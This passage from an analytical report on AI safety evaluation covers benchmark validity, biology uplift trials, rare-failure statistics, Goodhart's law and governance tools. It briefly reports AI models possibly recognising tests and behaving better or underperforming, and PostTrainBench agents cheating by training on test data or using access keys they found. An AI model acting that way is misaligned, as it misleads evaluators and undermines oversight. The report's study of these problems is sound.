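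That study used models from 2024 and earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 ability and safety benchmarks on 53 models and found that the problem persists. They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike, and whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them differently. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often failed the first check. Some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to ability than to one another, though the relationship with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

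A good result on one of the accuracy scores from BBQ, a bias benchmark, may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias. A question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

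*PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak link between a model's general ability and its tendency to take unsafe actions, and some of the most capable models were among the worst. So a high correlation between a benchmark's safety scores and general ability is a reason to distrust that benchmark, but researchers can still measure safety separately from ability.

A model can also get a low harm score because it is incompetent, as with a chatbot that knows no chemistry. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that fails at the task is rated safer. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models. On another benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and label them safe or unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B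 labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

R-Judge's main score has a flaw of its own. It uses F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" finds all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, even though those five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones and the program cannot.

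Weak models are also hard to grade. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran safety tests on 26 small language models, which often produced irrelevant text or gibberish. The graders in these tests give such answers half a point because they are neither harmful nor refusals. The models' ranking changed substantially when the researchers scored those answers in other reasonable ways.

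The best remedy is to check a safety test before relying on it. Its designers can check whether it agrees with other tests of the same concept, whether it merely tracks general ability, and how a program that always gives the same answer would score. They can also add a test of the opposite behavior, as China's standard does by testing both the questions a model should refuse and those it should answer. Desai and colleagues have published their data so that a researcher with a new benchmark can make these comparisons easily. Disagreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is bad, because "safety" covers many things. A model can protect privacy well while giving dangerous medical advice, so a single score should not stand for safety as a whole.

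### The result does not carry over to use

A test can measure exactly what its makers intended and still poorly predict what people will do with the model. The clearest evidence comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This gave reason to worry that a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work that had previously required training.

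In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

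Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

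Beginners with AI models got further through the intermediate steps, but they could not always tell when the advice was wrong. Forty per cent of them never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A computer-based study had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared the two studies and found that their models were of about the same age, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Even on the computer tasks, the models often did better alone than when beginners used them. A regulator who had seen only the computer results would have overestimated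 how much the models of 2025 helped in a laboratory.

The trial doesn't show that models gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also covered only beginners, while the teams of recent PhDs in Anthropic's threat scenario start with the skills these participants lacked.

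The trial also does not show how much later models help. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 were more accurate. Wrong advice had therefore held participants back as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and the advice is improving. How much this helps a beginner in practice is still unknown, because the improvement was measured outside the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

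The trial was still useful evidence for mid-2025. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also said that if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful, they would associate this with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

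One of the trial's organisers, in a post for METR (2026), proposes repeating such trials with newer models about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark. But it took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The proposal also depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which a company cannot do once it has let people download the model.

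For everyday harms, testers can get closer to real use with less effort by accounting for how often people make each kind of request. For each kind, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. The gap in real use would be wider than these rates suggest, because requests involving hate were nearly three times as common. In every 100,000 conversations, the model would fail to refuse about one request about self-harm and seven involving hate. The calculation does not account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than seven involving hate.

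### A clean record cannot rule out rare failures

Even a valid and realistic test can miss a failure that seldom happens. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer with probability *p* each time, independently of its other answers. The chance that it gives *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

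(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record of *n* trials would occur less than 5% of the time. For the auditor's 200 safe answers, the upper bound is 1.5%. (Wilson's formula gives 1.9%, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.)

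Suppose people send the chatbot ten million dangerous requests a day. The table shows how many unsafe answers a day each clean record leaves possible:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Unsafe answers a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

To establish that failures happen less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in all.

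Three million long tasks would cost too much to run, although three million short answers may be affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated network cost $168 per success. At that price, three million runs would cost about $500 million. A bound of one in a million may also be too weak for a disaster that a government would not accept even once, because a popular model does far more than a million tasks.

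The bound is usually even weaker, because the trials are not independent. Testers often make a large set of prompts by rewording a few. If the chatbot responds the same way to every wording of a request, the reworded prompts add no more evidence than repeating the originals.

Usually the answers will be partly alike. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is:

effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

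Here *m* is the number of wordings of each request, and *r* is the correlation between the answers to them, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. With three million trials, 1,000 wordings of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 30,000. The bound is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the tester thought.

Attackers violate the assumption more seriously, because they don't choose prompts at random. A strange string of words that gets past the safeguards might never turn up in three million random prompts, but once someone posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day. Every copy of the model also has the same weakness, whereas a brake fault in one car may not affect the next.

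The rule of three also applies only to the failures testers look for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and counted just two that search for entirely unforeseen kinds of failure.

When failures are rare, searching for them makes more sense than sampling at random. Experts and automated tools can start from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure and change them step by step. This doesn't produce a failure rate, because the prompts are deliberately untypical, but it can find a flaw that random tests would miss. Developers should also assume that some failures will get through, and limit the damage by restricting what an agent can reach, monitoring it in use, and making sure someone can stop it. Yu and colleagues also suggest a safety margin, like the extra strength engineers build into a bridge.

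### The measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. A measure may track what matters quite well while nobody has a reason to influence the result. Once money or permission depends on the result, people look for the easiest way to change it, which may not improve what matters.

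Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this pattern and turned the pollution controls up during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The American authorities made the scheme public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and repeating the test would have given the same wrong impression. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the fumes while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

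A developer can distort a measure without cheating. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true unsafe rate of 6%, and tests each on 200 new prompts. As before, each version has about a 23% chance of scoring below 5% by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is above 99%. If the developer releases the version with the best score, that chatbot will look safer than the others but still have a true unsafe rate of 6%.

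**Saturation.** As developers improve their models, a fixed test gradually stops showing which ones are better. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this on MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting the score.

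Under the simple statistical model that Keller and colleagues recommend, easy questions stop distinguishing between AI models as the models improve. Suppose one AI model has an ability of 4 and a better one has an ability of 5. On questions with a difficulty of 0, they get 98% and 99% right, a difference that chance could easily hide. On questions with a difficulty of 4.5, they get 38% and 62% right.

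Benchmarks often saturate because models have improved, so saturation is not always an example of Goodhart's law. Contamination and training aimed at the test can make it happen sooner. In either case, the score stops being informative just when models become powerful enough to worry about. For example, METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. In early 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

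New, harder questions make scores informative again, but few people can write them. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the cost of such questions rises faster and faster as models improve, and that private companies will pay for too few because everyone else shares the benefit. They propose public or partly public funding, with secret questions that the organisers keep replacing and open procedures for writing and scoring them. NIST's AITE platform already has some of these features.

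**Selective reporting.** A company can publish only its favourable test results, and could also block unfavourable reports from outside evaluators. Even if a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, it will score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance, so publishing only those results would make it look safer.

Researchers can also mislead themselves when they have only a few models to test. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and saw an apparent trade-off, in which models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have shown a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Wang and colleagues published both results, but a company with a commercial interest might have reported only the first.

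The best protection is for someone other than the developer to choose the tests in advance and publish every result. Preregistering a single test helps, but the plan has to cover the whole set of tests. It should also specify which version of a benchmark the company will use, since the two halves of BBQ in the table above measure quite different things.

**Recognising a test.** Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect laboratory emissions tests. A capable AI model may recognise a test without being programmed to, perhaps because the task is unusually tidy or the people in it seem invented. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, its test results don't show how it ordinarily behaves. A developer may unintentionally teach a model to do this by rewarding good behaviour mainly in artificial situations.

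Running more trials does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Three million trials without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a million, but only under test conditions. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also do worse than it is able to, and testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Agents can interfere with a test more directly. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, which gives agents limited computing power to improve another model. Some agents trained that model on the test data, downloaded a version someone else had already improved, or used access keys they had found. The designers had to build checks for cheating into the benchmark.

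Developers can base safety tests on real conversations, with protection for people's privacy, and compare how often the model misbehaves in the tests and in real use after release. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests. This comparison works only for failures that are common enough to observe and mild enough to tolerate, so for the most dangerous abilities developers also need safeguards that do not depend on the model behaving well.

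### Finding danger and certifying safety

An imperfect test can still find danger, even if it cannot establish safety. When experts directed GPT-6 Astra at a hardened browser, it produced working attacks, which showed that it could do so even without a valid scale of hacking ability. If it had produced none, the experts would not have known whether it lacked the ability or they had given it poor instructions.

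A bad test result should change a regulator's beliefs about a model far more than a good one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and a test finds it in 60 of them but also wrongly reports it in 9 of the 900 harmless models. A flagged model then has an 87% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test, while an unflagged one still has a chance of about 4%.

This holds only if false alarms are rare. They are rare when testers can confirm their findings, for example by running the attack, but not when an inaccurate grader marks nearly everything unsafe, as the ForbiddenQuestions grader does. A regulator that acted on every flag from that grader would restrict almost every model.

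Tests have sometimes given good evidence of safety too. When models did much worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out serious risk, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much with the work. METR's post explains that this reasoning stopped working once models began to beat the experts. A high score removes the easiest argument that a model is safe, though the laboratory trial showed that it doesn't prove the model is dangerous.

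Regulators can account for this difference in their rules. They could require safeguards as soon as a dangerous result is confirmed, but allow only the next step after a clean one, such as a limited release with monitoring. The clean result could also expire when the developer changes the model or when the test becomes too easy.

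## What measurement leaves out of governance

Suppose testers fixed every fault in the poison gas test and knew that the chatbot's unsafe rate was exactly 3%. The regulator would still not know who asks the dangerous questions, what they do with the answers, or what happens when a hundred companies build the same chatbot into their products. It would also have to decide whether 3% is too high.

### The same model in different hands

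*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two companies that use the same image-recognition model. One, a hospital, uses it to diagnose skin cancer and could harm patients if it is less accurate on darker skin. The other, a retailer, uses it to check returned goods and could lose money if fraudsters learn to fool it. The model has the same benchmark score in both settings, even though a mistake could kill a patient in the hospital and would lose the retailer about the price of a coat.

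The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model alone can rarely be called safe or unsafe. Their main concern is misuse, and their first example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harmful content is in the file, which isn't available to the model that writes the email. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write ordinary ones too.

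Disinformation poses the same problem. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, to be outside the model. They also think misuse is easier to detect after the fact, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than a single request. They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them.

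Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule does not help anyone decide where a given safeguard belongs. AI agents have strengthened this reply. The phishing example assumes that the model sees only the one email it writes. An agent that writes the email, builds the harmful file and takes over the victim's account sees the whole attack. Its developer can train it to refuse, and testers can measure whether it does, although an attacker may still split the work among several agents.

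The safety of personal advice also depends on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models common questions about health and money, and had another model grade the answers for safety on a scale from 1 to 7. When the grader had no information about the user, it scored the answers about 5, or "safe". When it was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". In a second experiment, adding up to five personal details to each question did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check the grader against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

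People may also fail to get good advice from a model that can give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. The three models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the odds of success were 1.76 times as high for people who used other sources, such as a web search. In 16 of 30 conversations examined, the user's first message left out important information. Simulated patients did better than the human participants, so they were a poor substitute for testing with people.

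The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a regulator can find out whether they do only by testing people and models together, as with the beginners in the biology laboratory.

### Harms with no single model to test

Suppose ten employers each use hiring software with a recall of 80%, so each program misses one suitable applicant in five. A suitable woman applies to all ten. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If all the employers use the same program and it gives her the same result every time, the chance is one in five. An auditor who tested the employers one at a time would measure a recall of 80% in either case.

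Some harms may also build up in one person over time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns, for example, that repeated reassurance from a chatbot could gradually weaken someone's independent judgement without any clearly harmful event. Each reply might pass a safety test. The paper presents this gradual weakening as something to investigate, not as an established effect.

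Concentration of power is harder still to detect with a test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines it as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. The experts rated it among the most severe risks for 2025 to 2030. Every model could pass its safety tests while a few companies gained control of services everyone else depends on. A safer model might speed this up by attracting more customers.

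Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged this risk. Five better-known risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up over half of acknowledgements. However, a company may be managing a risk it does not mention, and the sample left out developers not listed on a stock exchange.

A test can show that a model does an accountant's tasks well, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs. That also depends on wages, demand for accounting and employers' decisions. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cited research that found no significant effect on overall employment so far, but noted possible effects on junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

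Governments can measure employment, but the figures may come too late. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that the damage to institutions may already be deep by the time job losses show up in tax receipts or demand for social services. The figures also do not show which AI system, if any, was responsible. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, from a Singapore conference on AI, therefore proposes recording social conditions before a system is deployed, so that researchers can look for changes afterwards.

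### How much risk, and for whom

Other industries have official limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets its limit, but they could not work out what the limit should be by measuring aircraft. The aviation regulator, not the manufacturers, chose it.

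AI developers mostly choose their own limits, and usually express them as capabilities rather than as the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's code of practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows this. A signatory must state whether governments and other outsiders influence its decisions, but may answer that they do not. In grading one developer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk is acceptable.

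Some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, using their own previous model as the baseline. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth new model can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰), even though each one met the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning that total risk could grow unnoticed in this way as the baseline shifts.

A limit on total risk can also hide who bears it. Some industries accept a new risk if they reduce another by at least as much. Suppose driving software prevents ten injuries a year among car passengers but causes ten among cyclists. The total is unchanged, but the cyclists bear a new risk and get none of the benefit. Counting the injuries more accurately would not settle whether that is fair.

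Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that measures based on compute already favour some people's concerns over others'. These measures direct attention to the largest models and away from small, specialised systems. Ukraine's army, for example, uses modest hardware to run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. People in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face imported surveillance tools that no compute threshold covers.

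Gupta and Reddie also think compute thresholds give power to the few firms that own the computing infrastructure. Regulators depend on those firms for access and evidence, so the firms can influence which risks seem important and what kind of oversight seems possible. Small laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot afford to comply.

The argument about small systems is strong, but the one about costs applies less to California and New York, where the heavier duties fall only on large developers. Measures other than compute also depend on companies. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's consent to study the pace of the company's research. Gupta and Reddie still support measurement but want it improved. They propose regularly updated tests of the abilities that matter for weapons, whatever the size of the system.

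### Value choices in technical committees

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a related objection to the draft EU AI Act. They argued that standards bodies would write the real rules, because few companies would risk interpreting the law's broad requirements themselves. Jotwell (2021), a journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes their criticism of "standardisation bodies with no fundamental rights experience".

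Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* goes through the draft Act article by article to show how many such choices it contains. One article requires that any remaining risk be "judged acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it. Another requires that people be able to oversee an AI system, which leaves open how low the system's confidence must be before it warns them. A committee that sets this threshold at 80% is deciding which doubtful decisions people will look at more closely. Veale argues that if the committee leaves the figure to each company, it has not really written a standard.

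The committees often seem to have left hard choices about values unresolved. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed experts from JTC 21, the European committee, and found that standards bodies avoid these choices by keeping their texts general. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, likewise found that the two technical documents then available on data and bias did not confront the disputed questions. Parliament left the choices to the committees, which are passing many of them on to companies. The public can hardly follow this because the working papers are secret.

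### Two fair ways to choose 90 people

NIST faced a similar complaint about its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2. In March 2026, 18 civil rights and other groups wrote to the agency in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They supported consistent testing. But the alliance had tried out the guidance on language models that recommend houses, and it concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when testers choose what to measure. For AI in areas such as housing, lending and employment, the groups asked NIST to:

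- include tests for disparate treatment (different outputs for identical inputs) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for a protected group)
- have testers report results separately by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics
- support new benchmarks that can detect, for example, software that steers people of different races to different neighbourhoods
- recommend human review as well as automated scores, and require monitoring after release
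- advise organisations on what to do when a test finds harm.

These requests are reasonable, but adding fairness tests can produce conflicting results. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and an employer has time to interview 90. Sixty applicants from group A and 30 from group B are suitable, and the hiring software can identify them without error.

One definition of fairness is that suitable applicants should have the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to. Another is that the employer should interview the same share of applicants from each group.

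| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 30 |
| **Equal chances for suitable applicants:** interviews | 60 | 30 |
| Share of the group interviewed | 60% | 30% |
| Share of suitable applicants interviewed | 100% | 100% |
| **Equal shares of each group:** interviews | 45 | 45 |
| Share of the group interviewed | 45% | 45% |
| Share of suitable applicants interviewed | 75% | 100% |

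Equal chances leave group B with half as many interviews as group A, which a disparate impact test would flag. Equal shares mean that 15 suitable people from group A lose their interviews to 15 unsuitable people from group B. The software has to treat similar applications differently to achieve equal shares, which a disparate treatment test would flag.

Real software makes mistakes, but better software would not remove the conflict. For each group:

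share interviewed = recall × share suitable + false alarm rate × share unsuitable

The false alarm rate is the share of unsuitable applicants that the software picks. With a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% for both groups, the employer interviews 52% of group A and 31% of group B. If recall and the false alarm rate are the same for both groups, the employer can interview equal shares of each only when the groups have the same proportion of suitable people or the software cannot tell suitable people from unsuitable ones.

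The number of suitable people is also open to dispute. It usually comes from earlier recruiters' judgements. If they overlooked 15 suitable applicants in group B, the group really has 45 suitable applicants, and software that copies the recruiters perfectly misses a third of them. An employer could also reconsider which qualifications the job needs, or advertise more widely to attract more suitable applicants from group B.

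Choosing between the two definitions is a policy decision, because it depends on whether people care more about treating similar applicants alike or about sharing opportunities between groups. A statistician can calculate who would be worse off under each definition, and by how much, but has no special authority to choose between them.

### Replies to the critics

Many social harms can be measured, and measurement sometimes exposes harm that nobody in charge had noticed. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that Kempermann and colleagues mention, tested commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs. It found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a difference that an overall accuracy score had hidden. The hiring table likewise shows who gains and who loses under each definition of fairness.

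Standards bodies can also bring in more people. According to CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, the European Commission's draft request for AI standards required the committees to include civil society and human rights expertise. Davis and Schmidt report that the Commission repeated the instruction about expertise in January 2025. But a right to attend is of little use to groups that cannot fund the time, and Gornet found in interviews that academics and civil society experts often struggled to fund it.

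A standard can require a good process even when it cannot determine the right result. Gornet (2024) argues in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that no standard can certify that a system respects fundamental rights, because violations depend on the context and a court has to judge them. A hiring standard could still require the employer to consult workers, publish the results under both definitions of fairness, and explain its choice.

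Deciding without measurements may also be worse. A recruiter who relies on instinct can discriminate for years and leave no figures for a court to examine. The Commerce Department withdrew two of Anthropic's models on its own judgement and never published its reasons. These are good reasons to keep measuring, but someone who answers to the public should still decide what to do with the results.

### Rules that work without a safety score

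Governments have other tools that do not depend on testing a model in advance:

| Tool | What it covers that a score does not | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to a particular person in a particular setting | The victim has to know about the harm and trace its cause |
| Incident reporting | Failures that nobody thought to test for | There has to be an incident |
| Restrictions on use | Uses that people reject even if the system works well | Lawmakers have to foresee the use |
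| Whistleblower protection | Problems that a company knows about but does not publish | Someone has to be willing to speak |

**Liability.** Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make responsibility simple. A company would owe compensation only if its safety guarantee failed. They think developers should bear some of the cost of misuse but admit that nobody has a good way to divide it yet. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim for injuries from a defective product without proving negligence. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the directive, so the rejected job applicants would need another law.

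**Incident reporting.** Under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to stay silent. They are also expected to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice a problem. SCAI suggests an emergency response team, like those in cybersecurity, that would collect reports of failures and work with companies to fix them. Such a team could notice that ten employers had reported the same fault in the same hiring program.

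The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies however accurate the software is. It settles whether employers should monitor their workers' feelings at all, which can't be determined by measuring accuracy.

**Whistleblower protection.** An employee may know about a bad test result that the company left out of its report, or a warning that managers ignored. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for a dedicated channel for anonymous reports at the EU AI Office. The office opened a confidential reporting tool that November.

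None of these tools does much about lost jobs or the concentration of power, where there may be no victim with a clear claim, no incident to report and no single use to ban. Those problems belong mostly to competition, tax and employment policy. Saeri and colleagues propose a milder remedy, requiring companies to report on a standard list of AI risks and what they are doing about each. They note that when Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. Unlike emissions, though, power has no agreed unit of measurement.
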